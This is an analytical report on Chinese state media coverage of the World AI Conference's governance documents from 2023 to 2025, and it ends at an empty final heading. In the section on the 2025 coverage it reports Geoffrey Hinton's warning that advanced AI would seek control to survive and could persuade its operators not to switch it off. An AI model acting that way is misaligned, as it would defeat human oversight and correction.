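# Chinese state media coverage of the World AI Conference's governance documents, 2023 to 2025

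## What are the conference, the initiative and the three news outlets?

The city of Shanghai and several central government bodies have hosted the World AI Conference (WAIC) annually since 2018. The conference released the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance in July 2024 and the Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, the latter on the day that China's premier proposed a world AI cooperation organization. In October 2023, between the 2023 and 2024 conferences, Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's statement of principles for governing AI internationally.

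Chinese state media, meaning news organisations that the Chinese state or the Communist Party owns or directs, covered these documents for readers at home and abroad. This report examines Xinhua, the state news agency; People's Daily, the Party's central newspaper; and The Paper, a digital news outlet in Shanghai. To judge what the outlets stressed or left out, a reader needs to know what the conference was like before 2024, what the Initiative contains, and who controls each outlet.

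### From industry fair to diplomatic meeting

The early conferences were mostly about business. *World-class platform for AI cooperation and exchange* (2025), a year-by-year history in the state-owned English-language newspaper China Daily, gives 72,000 guests from more than 40 countries for 2018 and treats that year as the start of Shanghai's AI industry. The main event in 2019 was a conversation between Elon Musk and Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. In 2020 the conference moved online and drew more than 250 million views. The history first mentions governance in its entry for 2024, when the organisers renamed the event the World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance.

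That history is slightly oversimplified, because participants had already issued two governance documents with "Shanghai" in their titles in 2018, one on the safe development of AI and one on AI and the rule of law. Wen Hui Bao, a Shanghai daily, reported both on 20 September 2018. The same page carried Fan Liping 樊丽萍 (2018), *深度融合整体转型 主力军要上主战场*, an article on press reform that also explains who owns The Paper. The safety document came out of a forum on privacy, opaque algorithms and liability for harm. Its signatories acknowledged some worries about AI but left how to address them for further thought.

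The change is clearer in the list of hosts. At a press briefing in June 2023, the Shanghai Municipal Government (2023) named seven national co-hosts: the economic planning commission, the ministries for industry and for science, the internet regulator, the academies of sciences and of engineering, and the national science association. At the briefing for the 2025 edition, the Shanghai Municipal Government (2025) listed the Ministry of Foreign Affairs first, though it had not been on the 2023 list, and the ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, Sun Xiaobo, helped answer reporters' questions.

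The programme changed in the same direction. Each year the organisers summarise it with the formula "1+1+2+10+N". Between 2023 and 2025, the second "1" changed from a closing ceremony to a high-level meeting on global AI governance, and the "10" changed from themed forums to ministerial-level forums.

More senior officials took part in the conference's opening in 2024 than in 2023. Shanghai's Party secretary and mayor attended the 2023 opening, where the speakers included executives from Huawei, Microsoft, SenseTime and Tesla, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AIGC and robots take spotlight as WAIC 2023 opens in Shanghai* (2023). In 2024, Premier Li Qiang, the head of the central government, gave the opening address, which China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024) reported as a call for international cooperation.

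### The 2023 edition as a baseline

The 2023 conference ran from 6 to 8 July, three months before Xi announced the Initiative. Coverage of that conference therefore suggests how these outlets treated governance when they had no national line on it to promote.

At the June briefing, city officials promised papers on the ethics of foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT), on risk assessment and on the law of autonomous driving. They also described the conference as, among other things, a "governance council". *Ethical guidelines, risk assessment on AI released at WAIC* (2023), published on Shine, the website of the newspaper Shanghai Daily, credits the ethical guidelines and the risk assessment to Tongji University, which unveiled them at a forum in the city's Yangpu District. The university and the technology company Baidu also published a white paper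 on who is legally responsible when a fully self-driving car is at fault.

The formal titles are in a closing report for the state broadcaster CCTV, Yang Jing 杨静 and Bai Tingjun 白廷俊 (2023), in *2023世界人工智能大会闭幕 32个重大产业签约总额达288亿元*. Translated, they are:

- operational guidelines on ethical norms for large AI models;
- a risk assessment framework for AI-generated content, version 1.0;
- a self-discipline convention on the ethics of generative AI, in draft for comment.

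Yang and Bai do not say who wrote any of the papers. They list them near the end, after 32 industrial projects worth 28.8 billion yuan and more than 30 new models. Judging by the titles, the papers were meant for developers and companies and did not set out how countries should govern AI together.

Xinhua's (2023) report on the opening day led with a record number of companies, more than 400, followed by the size of China's core AI industry (500 billion yuan), the number of AI firms (over 4,300) and the productivity of digital factories. It does not use the words "governance", "ethics" or "safety". This is only weak evidence of Xinhua's priorities, since the papers came out after the first day. But city officials had announced them a week earlier, and Xinhua's reporters evidently did not think them worth mentioning.

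People's Daily had more time before it published *China's AI industry achieves fruitful outcomes* (Xie, Shen and Huang, 2023) in English on 14 July. The article opened with attendance records (133 forums and over 177,000 in-person visits), then turned straight to the investment and business that the conference had attracted. Searches found none of The Paper's own articles on the 2023 conference, though it very probably ran some, so the baseline uses only the two national outlets.

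Other state media did write about safety that year, but they presented it as a concern of experts, not as the Chinese government's position. *Developing trustworthy and responsible AI essential* (2023), from CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel, attributed the point to experts, as did Shine's *Experts call for ethically responsible AI solutions* (2023).

Wen Hui Bao is a useful check because it covered the conference closely in both years. Its preview of the 2023 conference listed ten topics, with "rule of law and safety" ninth, between big data and blockchain (Wen Hui Bao, 2023). The next day, Wen Hui Bao (2023) reported that the strongest impression of the conference was of companies putting large models to practical use.

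A year later the paper's tone was quite different. Zhang Yi 张懿 (2024) argued in a signed commentary on 7 July 2024, *平衡发展与治理，构筑AI时代商业文明人文理念*, that the six earlier editions had kept to the theme of development and that 2024 was the first to display the label "AI governance". Zhang had been more careful two days earlier, in a news report that shared a page with Shi Bozhen's 史博臻 (2024) *双轮并行，“发展治理”成核心共识*. There Zhang wrote that every edition had had a section on governance, but never at such a high level or with so many sessions and participants. The earlier account fits the record better, given the two documents of 2018 and the papers of 2023. The conference had long covered governance, but 2024 was the first year the central government took it up there.

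### What the Initiative contains

China (2025) reproduced the Initiative in Chinese and English in a submission to a United Nations commission on science and technology. The text has three introductory paragraphs and eleven proposals, nearly all of which begin "We should". It creates no obligations, sets no deadlines and commits no money. The submission dates the Initiative to 20 October 2023, while AGORA's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, gives 18 October.

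The general principles are broad enough that few governments would object to them. AI should be "people-centered" and serve human well-being. Countries should give equal weight to development and security, put ethics first, protect personal data and avoid discrimination. They should decide by consensus and move gradually.

The passages on sovereignty are more pointed. Under the initiative, anyone who supplies AI products or services to another country should respect its sovereignty and strictly obey its laws. The Chinese version, but not the English, also says suppliers should accept that country's legal jurisdiction. China opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's internal affairs and "social systems". It also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and the disruption of supply chains through "technological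 monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The text names no country, but that last phrase seems to refer to American restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China.

On safety, China proposes a system for testing AI and rating it by risk, with stricter management for higher risks. It calls on developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It also calls on governments to work together to keep AI out of the hands of terrorists and organised criminals, and on all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent about military uses. The proposal does not specify what a test would measure or who would stop a system that failed it.

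The final proposal is that all countries should have equal rights, opportunities and rules in AI governance, and that developing countries should have more representation and a greater voice in it. It also calls on other countries to offer them cooperation and assistance to close the gap in AI and in the capacity to govern it. Later Chinese documents expand this into capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to use and govern AI. They also use the term "Global South" for developing countries as a group.

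In the last sentence of the Initiative, China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" on establishing an international institution to govern AI. This is a modest commitment, because it places the talks within the UN but leaves open what powers the institution would have and whether it would be a UN body.

Some of the Initiative's vocabulary soon appeared in coverage of the conference. The Initiative contains the phrase "open, fair, and efficient governing mechanisms", and Xinhua's *2024 World AI Conference on global governance opens in Shanghai* (2024) listed an "open, fair and effective governance mechanism" among the event's aims. Xinhua's opening-day report from 2023 contains no similar wording.

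### Who owns the outlets, and what they are for

Xinhua belongs to the State Council, China's central government. It sells and distributes news to other media in Chinese and many foreign languages. It is also the usual channel for official announcements and authorised accounts of what leaders said. On major political occasions, other Chinese outlets often print Xinhua's text instead of writing their own.

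People's Daily is the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Party members and officials read it to learn the leadership's position and how firmly the leadership holds it. Its website and English articles, such as the one by Xie and colleagues, bring the same material to a wider audience.

The Paper (Pengpai in Chinese) publishes online for a general audience and competes for readers with commercial news sites. It is owned by Shanghai United Media Group, which was formed in October 2013 by decision of the city's Party committee. Fan reported in 2018 that The Paper had 121 million mobile users and more than 9.4 million daily active users, but these figures came from the group itself and are now old. The group's Party secretary and president, Qiu Xin, told Fan that its purpose was to raise the influence of Shanghai's media, and that this influence had to rest on "correct guidance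 of public opinion", the Party's phrase for keeping news in line with its policy. The Paper thus has more freedom than the national outlets in style, and perhaps in subject, but it works under Party direction as they do.

The same group owns Wen Hui Bao and Sixth Tone, an English-language site for foreign readers. Sixth Tone is a sister publication of The Paper, and Fan lists the two as separate products. An article in Sixth Tone is therefore evidence of what the group told foreigners, not of what The Paper told its Chinese readers.

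### Reading the genres, and counting the copies

These outlets publish several kinds of text about official documents, and an omission does not mean the same thing in all of them.

A full-text release prints an official document without reporting or comment. It is the best source for the document's contents but shows almost nothing about the outlet's opinion of it. Editors choose only the headline, the placement and perhaps an introductory line, which is worth checking because it may name the document's issuer. The Initiative circulated in this way. The Chinese Consulate General in Sydney's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) has "Full Text" in its heading, while the commerce ministry's copy is labelled a repost and credits the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023).

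A report of a leader's speech closely follows the leader's own words. China Daily's 2024 article on Li Qiang begins with China's readiness to work with other countries before mentioning that Li made the remarks at a conference. Such a report is good evidence of what the government wanted to emphasise. If something is missing, either the speaker or the editors may have left it out, and readers need the full speech to tell which.

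Outlets use commentaries to argue for a position. Zhang's commentary, published under the journalist's own name, makes a bolder claim than Zhang had made in the news pages. Many commentaries in People's Daily carry a column's byline instead. The most important of these for AI governance is "He Yin", the byline of the international affairs column, which represents the newspaper's position rather than one writer's opinion.

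Outside specialists write expert columns under their own names and titles. Their views may well be sincere, but an editor chose the writers, and many of them also advise the government or run institutes with a stake in the policy. The same caution applies to experts in news reports. Shi, for instance, gives much of an article to Xue Lan, who heads an institute for international AI governance at Tsinghua University. Xue was presenting a collection of the institute's research on global governance and "the Chinese solution".

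Journalists decide what to cover in a correspondent's report and in what order, so these reports are the best evidence of an outlet's own emphasis. This is why the 2023 reports by Xinhua and People's Daily make a reasonable baseline, even though there are so few of them.

Other sites repost the outlets' articles, so a search can return six pages that contain only three pieces of reporting. Xinhua's preview of the 2023 conference appeared on the central government's website as *Shanghai to host major artificial intelligence event in July* (Xinhua, 2023), and a day later on a Shanghai government site as *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2023* (Xinhua, 2023). Its opening-day report is on Women of China, which credits only the agency, and on the news portal LINE Today, which also names the reporters, as *Record number of companies attend global AI conference in Shanghai* (Li, Zhou and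 Gong, 2023). The People's Daily article by Xie and colleagues is on at least two sites for foreign investors and traders.

Readers can usually recognize a copy by a dateline such as "SHANGHAI, July 6 (Xinhua)" or by matching opening sentences under different headlines. Copies add no support for a claim, since nobody at the other sites checked it. They do show how widely a text was republished, and a repost on a ministry's or consulate's site shows that officials were willing to have it there.

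## How did they report the Shanghai Declaration in 2024?

Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai, released the declaration at the conference's opening ceremony on 4 July 2024. The next day the city posted the full text in English, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024). The text is about 1,000 words, so a reader can check the news reports against it line by line.

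### What the declaration contains

The first and longest of the declaration's five parts is about development. It calls for more research, more trained people, a "free and orderly" flow of data, and wider use of AI in industry, starting with manufacturing, logistics and mining. It also calls for a fairer distribution of AI infrastructure and an end to technical barriers. The last two paragraphs of this part are about equality and sovereignty. The declaration says all countries should have equal rights and opportunities to develop AI and should write AI laws to suit their own conditions. It also says anyone supplying AI abroad should obey the receiving country's laws and respect its social system, religion and values.

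The safety section of the Shanghai Declaration begins with data protection and privacy. It then calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and encourages each country to test AI according to its level of risk and to set up ethical reviews. Its other measures target hacking, disinformation, the theft of personal data, and the use of AI by terrorists and organised criminals. The Shanghai Declaration says human decision-making and supervision should remain the basis for managing risk. It does not discuss military AI or how people might lose control of very capable systems.

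The remaining parts are shorter. The governance part proposes a global mechanism with the United Nations as the "main channel", a greater voice for developing countries, shared practices for testing and certifying AI, and stronger accountability. The part on public participation and literacy promises consultations, surveys and education about AI. The part on quality of life promotes AI in environmental protection, energy, healthcare, education and elderly care.

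The declaration is not legally binding. It has no signatories, deadlines or budget, and no body to check on progress. Many of its verbs would suit a treaty ("We agree", "We resolve", "We decide to jointly combat"), but the drafters never say who "we" are. In the closing paragraph they look forward to "positive responses from governments", which suggests that governments had not already agreed to the text. The declaration from the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, eight months earlier, did have named parties. Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) listed China, the United States, Britain and the European Union among them.

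### Who issued it?

News outlets differed on whether they attributed the declaration to China or to Shanghai. Xinhua's English report of 6 July, *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024), attributed it to China, saying that "China underscored" the importance of ethical AI in a declaration "unveiled at" the conference. China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024) reported that "the city also released" the declaration, and treated it as part of Shanghai's effort to become a centre for AI. *Shanghai to Promote Safe AI Development, Become Leading Hub* (Jin and Qian, 2024), published by the Shanghai business news service Yicai, also named Shanghai as the issuer. Zhu Shenshen's *Call for international cooperation in growth and governance of AI* (2024), published by Shine, combined the two accounts, reporting that the declaration represented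 "China's stance" and that the city's Party chief released it.

Other reports named the conference as the issuer. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony of 2024 World AI* (2024) states that "the conference issued" the declaration. CGTN (2024) did not name an issuer, reporting only that the declaration "was issued at the opening session".

These versions give the document quite different standing. If China issued it, it is a statement of national policy that other governments can quote back to Beijing, but it is only one country's position, and China is the only party to the words "we agree". If Shanghai issued it, it has little weight abroad, because a Chinese city does not make foreign policy. If the conference issued it, readers may assume that participants from more than 50 countries consented. Xinhua, China Daily and Shine did not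 mention a negotiation, a vote or a list of those who agreed.

Zhu's version is probably closest to the truth. The UN's industrial development agency, which sent a delegation, listed the Shanghai government as a co-host alongside eight national bodies, with the foreign ministry first (UNIDO, 2024). The city is unlikely to have released a declaration on global governance, at a ceremony the premier addressed, without central approval. The joint hosting could also explain the confusion over who issued the declaration, and there is no sign that editors coordinated the different wordings. The central government's website reposted the China Daily article with "the city" as the issuer. In July 2026 Kankan News, the Shanghai broadcaster's news site, still wrote that Shanghai had issued the declaration.

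### Xinhua's English report

Only one sentence of Xinhua's 14-paragraph report is explicitly about the declaration's content. The opening sentence also seems to borrow from the declaration, since China's call for AI that is "safe, reliable, inherently controllable and equitable" closely matches a list in the declaration's introduction.

Xinhua correctly reported that the declaration supports ethical and responsible development, but added that China was "advocating for the use of AI to bolster the capabilities of developing nations", which no passage quite matches. The declaration mentions developing countries once, in a call for more representation. The nearest passages are about distributing infrastructure fairly and improving AI skills "around the world". Xinhua's description better fits Premier Li Qiang's speech or the UN resolution of 1 July on capacity-building, so the reporters may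 have conflated these with the declaration.

Xinhua left out most of the rest of the declaration, including data flows, industrial uses, testing based on risk level, the UN's role as the main channel, and public consultation. Instead, it included remarks from seven people. The four Chinese speakers were Li, the science minister Yin Hejun, the vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu, and Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The others were the head of the American chip-design software company Synopsys, an analyst at a Washington consultancy, and Brazil's deputy consul-general in Shanghai.

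Xinhua reported that attendees from around the world had "widely endorsed" China's proposal for global AI governance. It did not say whether this meant the declaration or Xi's Initiative, and the remarks it printed from foreign speakers do not support the claim, since none of them mentions a Chinese proposal. Sassine Ghazi of Synopsys said that the way to balance innovation and responsibility was to "work together globally". George Chen, the analyst, said it was understandable for Washington to seek an advantage over Beijing, and warned against letting AI become a weapon. The Brazilian diplomat described a gap between the Global South and developed countries and looked forward to visiting Chinese AI institutions.

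*中国为全球人工智能治理贡献智慧* (2024), an article on Huanqiu, Global Times' Chinese-language site, has the same weakness. In it, Yao Xu, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, said that the declaration had received a positive response from all quarters, but the article gives no example alongside the remark.

### What Xinhua cut from Li Qiang's speech

Xinhua's *Chinese premier urges consensus-building among countries on AI development* (2024) is a short English account of Li's opening address. The foreign ministry published a longer one the same evening. Li does not mention the declaration in either account, but both report its release in a separate line near the end.

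Xinhua gave Li's three suggestions as headings only: deepen cooperation on innovation, promote inclusive development, and strengthen joint governance. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs included what Li wanted under each:

- On innovation, countries should allow data to flow across borders, trade equipment freely and keep supply chains stable.
- On inclusion, they should help developing countries build capacity and offer cheap AI services to small businesses and the public.
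- On governance, they should coordinate their rules and technical standards and set up an international mechanism open to all.

"Free trade in equipment" is the most pointed item, because the American export restrictions cover chipmaking machines as well as chips. Xinhua's account left it out, so foreign readers learned that the premier favoured cooperation in general, but not that he had made a specific request that conflicts with American policy. Xinhua did keep Li's remarks on what China had already contributed, including the Initiative and the UN resolution.

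Xinhua probably made the cuts more to save space and time than to conceal anything. China Daily's website carried Xinhua's account at 19:18, more than three hours before the time on the ministry's version. Xinhua also dropped Li's reference to a letter that Xi Jinping had sent to the first conference in 2018, which a state agency would have little reason to hide. Chinese readers could find Li's requests in more detail elsewhere, for example in *推动人工智能共治共享，世界需要“中国方案”* (2024), a commentary on Huanqiu.

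### "Small yard, high fence"

In a short Chinese commentary, *共同走向更加美好的智能未来* (2024), Xinhua wrote more bluntly that China firmly opposes building a "small yard, high fence" (小院高墙) in AI.

The phrase "small yard, high fence" comes from American policy debates. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, used it for a policy of strict controls (the high fence) on a limited set of technologies important to national security (the small yard), while leaving most other trade alone. American officials used the phrase to stress how narrow the restrictions were, but Chinese officials and media use it as a criticism. Xinhua's commentary ties it to technological monopoly and unilateral sanctions that create barriers to development.

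The commentary then moves to Li's list, including free trade in equipment, and from there to the declaration's passage on technology transfer, fair distribution of infrastructure and avoiding technical barriers. This order makes "avoiding technical barriers" look like an objection to American export controls, but in the declaration the phrase is one item in a list, and the declaration does not mention sanctions, export controls or any particular country. In trade policy, "technical barriers" often means incompatible product standards and regulations, and the same part of the declaration calls for countries to share standards.

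Xinhua's reading is still plausible. At the same conference, Ma Zhaoxu opposed attempts to monopolise AI resources or form exclusive alliances, so the foreign ministry clearly had such restrictions in mind. But the declaration's vague wording is easier for foreign participants to accept than Xinhua's more specific reading.

The English report does not use the phrase "small yard, high fence", and it includes Chen's sympathetic remark about Washington, which the commentary lacks. Different reporters are unlikely to explain these differences. A repost of the English report, *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (Zhou, You et al., 2024), lists Gong Wen and Zhou Lin in its byline, and two reporters with matching Chinese names worked on the commentary. Xinhua may have softened its tone for foreign readers, but much of the gap could come from the difference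 between a report and a commentary.

### Diplomacy, industry or local pride?

Ten searches found none of The Paper's reports from that week. As with its 2023 coverage, the reports are probably missing because search engines haven't indexed them, not because the outlet gave the subject low priority.

The search found only one text by The Paper, an essay from July 2026, when Xi attended the conference in person. The essay presents the event as high diplomacy. Its one-sentence history of China's role goes from the 2023 Initiative to the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization and omits the Shanghai Declaration. But almost any Chinese outlet would have led with diplomacy when Xi was on stage, so the essay is a poor guide to how The Paper covered the declaration in 2024.

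Other Shanghai media are an imperfect substitute, and their emphasis changed during the week. On opening day Zhu put the declaration first and UNIDO's new AI centre second, followed by industry figures and the views of scientists and executives. By the close, attendance and investment totals came ahead of governance. SHINE's *Record 300,000 visitors attend World AI Conference* (2024) opened with attendance, investment and the city's development plans. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2024 wraps up in Shanghai with fruitful outcomes* (2024) began its list of outcomes with 24 industrial projects worth more than 40 billion yuan. Even the national China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024) put the 40 billion yuan in agreements and the "birth" of the declaration in the same sentence.

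Kankan News 看看新闻 (2024) started with humanoid robots and then asked what "Shanghai experience" the city could contribute to governing AI worldwide. Xinmin Evening News 新民晚报 (2024) chose a national theme for its 7 July page, running a headline about sending out the loudest "Chinese voice" on AI next to an article on whether machines would replace teachers. Shanghai's outlets thus covered the event as diplomacy, industry news and a local achievement, often on the same page. People's Daily had a narrower focus. The People's Daily Online commentary *2024 World AI Conference Governing AI for Good and for All* (2024) presented the conference as a step in carrying out Xi's Initiative.

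### How much space did safety get?

One might expect Chinese state media to play down safety and dwell on development and access. A word count gives a rough test.

In the English text of the declaration, the development part comes first and has about 340 words. The safety part has about 270, governance 125, quality of life 65 and public participation 60. If quality of life is counted with development, and the governance paragraphs on testing and accountability are counted with safety, development has about 405 words and safety about 325. On either count, development is about a quarter longer than safety.

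Xinhua's English report, by contrast, gives more space to risk. Of its roughly 535 words, about 240 are on risks and responsible use, and about 190 are on developing countries and opposition to monopolies and exclusive alliances. The exact split depends on how one classifies a few mixed paragraphs. However, the report includes almost nothing from the declaration's part on safety. It mentions Zhou Bowen's worries about data leaks and bias and Yin Hejun's call for human oversight, but omits that the declaration encourages countries to test AI by level of risk.

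The Chinese commentary has three main sections, on barriers to innovation, the gap between rich and poor countries, and safety. Xinhua quotes the declaration in the first two but not in the third, where it cites a warning from Xue Lan of Tsinghua University that is far more alarming than anything in the declaration. Xue warned that if AI went out of control, the conflict would be between silicon-based and carbon-based life and could threaten human survival.

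Shanghai's papers varied in emphasis. On 5 July, Wen Hui Bao reported on a forum about governing the most advanced AI and wrote that countries needed to work together against extreme risks. Two days later, in a commentary in the same paper, Zhang set aside false outputs, privacy leaks and copyright disputes as short-term risks that most people already knew about. Zhang wrote that the urgent task was balanced development, so that poorer countries would not fall behind.

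In the journal East Asia Forum, Fudan University scholar Cai Cuihong gave foreign readers yet another emphasis. *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (Cai 蔡, 2024) says that the declaration "emphasises the safety and ethics of AI". The declaration's introduction does single out safety and ethics as challenges, but most of the document is about other things.

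## How did they report the Action Plan and the proposed organization in 2025?

On 26 July 2025, its opening day, the conference released the Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposed an intergovernmental body called the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China was considering Shanghai for its headquarters. The plan had far more text to report on, but several outlets paid more attention to the organization, and Sixth Tone did not mention the plan.

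### What the plan contains

The official English text of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is about 1,500 words long, 50% longer than the Shanghai Declaration. Its introduction lists six principles: promoting AI for good and in the service of humanity, respecting national sovereignty, aligning AI with development goals, keeping it safe and controllable, upholding fairness and inclusiveness, and cooperating openly.

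The Action Plan lists thirteen actions. The first four, on building and using AI, cover wide participation, fewer technology barriers, applications in fields from manufacturing to poverty relief, and more clean power, networks and data centres. Six others cover training data, energy and water use, technical standards, early adoption by public services, the UN's Global Digital Compact, and dialogue among companies, researchers and officials. The remaining three, on open source, safety and capacity-building, contain much of the detail.

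Open source means publishing software, or an AI model, so that others can use and modify it. Under the fifth action, countries should build open-source communities and secure platforms across borders, share technical documentation, and make upstream and downstream products compatible. They should also set up a compliance system and safety guidelines for these communities. Only "non-sensitive" technology resources should flow openly, but the plan does not define "sensitive", so each government could presumably decide for itself.

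The tenth action, on safety, is the longest, at about 160 words. It calls for timely risk assessments, a system for testing and evaluating AI, stricter management of riskier uses, and shared information about threats. It also calls for developers to protect the data they collect for training and make their systems easier to interpret, and for governments to explore ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse.

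The twelfth action encourages leading AI countries to help developing ones. It lists joint laboratories, infrastructure projects, training programmes, shared datasets, and platforms through which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments. It also lists "matchmaking events" between suppliers and buyers, which would help Chinese companies find customers and poorer countries find technology.

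The plan is more specific than the 2024 declaration about how to achieve its goals. It names three international standards bodies and proposes efficiency standards for AI's use of energy and water. But like the declaration, it has no deadlines, budget or signatories, and it proposes only to "explore" many of its newer ideas, including tracing AI services and a global platform for sharing data.

The plan covers safety less fully than the declaration in some ways. Its safety action takes up about 11 percent of the text, while the declaration's safety part took up more than a quarter. The actual drop is smaller, because the plan has safety measures elsewhere, such as regular checks on AI in public services. But it has nothing that corresponds to the declaration's passages on human supervision, disinformation and terrorism.

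Scientists meeting in Shanghai released a "Shanghai Consensus" on the evening before the conference opened, according to Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. They wanted developers to let third parties test advanced models before deployment, and to warn governments if a model could, for example, help a non-expert make biochemical weapons. They also wanted countries to agree on limits that AI developers must not cross, with ways to verify compliance. The Action Plan contains no such limits and no duty to report dangerous capabilities.

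### The first day's reports

Xinhua's *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025) gave the full text in Chinese, with one introductory line crediting the conference. Huanqiu's copy lists People's Daily as its source but ends with a Xinhua dateline. The text thus passed through three outlets, and none added any reporting.

The Chinese and English texts differ slightly in the first paragraph. In Chinese, AI "can also be" (也可以是) an international public good. The foreign ministry's English text omits the qualifier and calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". Geopolitechs kept it by translating the phrase as "a potential international public good".

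Xinhua's English story on the organization, *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (Wang and Ma, 2025), attributed the news to "sources involved in the matter", although Li had announced the proposal in public that morning. The sources gave more detail than the official account of Li's speech, which had only one sentence on WAICO. Their explanation closely matches Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu's speech that afternoon (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025), so they were probably ministry officials or people reading from a ministry briefing.

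Both accounts listed three aims for the organization. It would promote cooperation on innovation, partly by connecting suppliers with buyers. It would help the Global South build capacity. It would also bring countries' development strategies, rules and technical standards closer together, leading gradually to a widely accepted framework for governing AI.

One sentence from this material reappeared across the coverage. It calls the proposal an important step for multilateralism and a practical response to the Global South. Xinhua attributed it to unnamed sources, and Ma Zhaoxu said it openly. In Global Times, Chen Zishuai 陈子帅 and Zhang Weilan 张蔚蓝 (2025) introduced it with "observers believe" (观点认为). People's Daily printed it as the newspaper's own statement, as did China Daily in a vocabulary lesson on the new organization's name. A second Global Times article, by Wang Hui 王辉 and Wen Jian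 文简 (2025), quoted a similar sentence from a Spanish newspaper, which had cited Chinese sources. All of these versions very likely go back to the ministry, though a reader who saw them all might take them for several independent judgements.

The first reports did not mention who would join the proposed organization, how members would make decisions, whether those decisions would be binding, or who would fund it. Ma Zhaoxu said that China would discuss "relevant arrangements" with interested countries, and Xinhua repeated this. Only Wang Hui and Wen Jian said directly that the details and timing were still undisclosed, and they took this from foreign press coverage.

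### How People's Daily and Sixth Tone reported Hinton's warning

People's Daily's correspondents Cui Yin 崔寅, Shen Wenmin 沈文敏 and Chen Shangwen 陈尚文 (2025) had a few more days to write *共同推进人工智能发展和治理*, which they divided into innovation, shared benefits, and governance and safety. They gave the Action Plan itself one sentence, which follows Ma Zhaoxu's description almost clause by clause without crediting it. They reported that the plan drew on many countries' experience and addressed energy, but did not mention open-source platforms, risk testing or joint laboratories.

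The reporters were more concrete about what AI might do for poorer countries. They quoted Abdon Atangana, an African mathematician, who said AI could give students information they once lacked because they didn't have good libraries. They also reported that China's weather service had donated a disaster-warning system to Djibouti and Mongolia.

State media's treatment of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI and a Nobel laureate in physics, is more revealing. In a keynote speech on 26 July, which Geopolitechs published in translation, Hinton argued that people would probably build AI more intelligent than themselves. He said such systems would seek more control to survive and achieve their goals, and that people could not rely on switching them off because the systems could persuade their operators not to.

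Hinton compared this to keeping a tiger cub as a pet. The owner can either train the tiger never to attack or get rid of it. But at least some countries would keep AI because it is so valuable in healthcare, education and other fields. That leaves only training, which nobody yet knows how to do. Hinton therefore proposed an international network of AI safety institutes. Countries could share methods for making AI benevolent even if they kept secret their methods for making it smarter.

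Sixth Tone's *As AI Booms, China Proposes Global Governance Body for Ethical Oversight* quoted Hinton's tiger comparison up to the line "we have no way to eliminate it" but left out his proposal for dealing with the danger.

In People's Daily, Cui and colleagues reported Hinton as saying that an important challenge is to make AI extremely intelligent yet content to assist people, and that this requires global cooperation. They kept his proposal to share research on keeping AI benevolent, but left out his tiger comparison, the systems' drive for control, and the difficulty of switching them off. They also reported that AI has irreplaceable value in healthcare, education and climate work. Hinton had made this point to explain why people could not avoid the danger by giving up AI, but the article presented it only as praise for the technology.

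The same article did cover other safety concerns. It paraphrases Ngaire Woods of Oxford University, who warned that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) were turning isolated safety problems into systemic ones, which industry could hardly manage by regulating itself. But the article left out the possibility that people might lose control of AI. One article is not enough to tell whether this was editorial caution or just a compressed paraphrase.

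Sixth Tone reported Li's proposal in the fourth paragraph of an article mostly about companies, including a maker of AI video tools and the finance company Ant Group. Searches again found no article by The Paper on either of that summer's announcements.

### Liang Zheng's column and the American plan

On 23 July, three days before the Action Plan came out, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Xinhua's story on the proposed organization, People's Daily's correspondents and Sixth Tone did not mention it. Wang Hui and Wen Jian mentioned it, citing Reuters, which described it as an attempt to stay ahead of China by exporting more AI products to allies.

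On 15 August, Xinhua published an expert column comparing the Chinese and American plans directly. In *Column*, Liang (2025) contrasted the Chinese plan's "global solidarity" with the American plan's calls for tighter export controls and for countering certain countries' influence in international bodies. Liang Zheng is vice dean of the Tsinghua University institute that Xue Lan heads. Xinhua added a note that the views were the author's own.

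As evidence of solidarity, Liang noted that "global" appears 20 times in the plan and "international" 16 times. These counts are correct for the Chinese text, including the title, but eight of the 20 uses of "global" are in names and set phrases, such as "Global Digital Compact" and "Global South". Frequent use of the word also does not show that other countries helped write the plan or will carry it out.

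Liang's comparison is also uneven. The American document is a national strategy, while the Chinese one is an appeal to other countries, so one would expect them to sound different. A fairer comparison would set the American plan beside China's domestic AI policy. Geopolitechs noted that both plans promote innovation, infrastructure and open source, similarities that Liang left out.

Liang called the existing international consensus on AI governance "fragile, weakly binding, and uneven in implementation". The column presents the Action Plan as a step from consensus to implementation, but the plan is not binding either. Although Liang opened with a warning that AI was approaching a "technological singularity", when technological growth becomes uncontrollable, the column describes none of the measures in the plan's safety action. In an interview with Chen and Zhang on the day of the release,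 Liang had said that governance in the Chinese sense "is not regulation" but a way to promote development and ensure safety.

### Who issued the plan?

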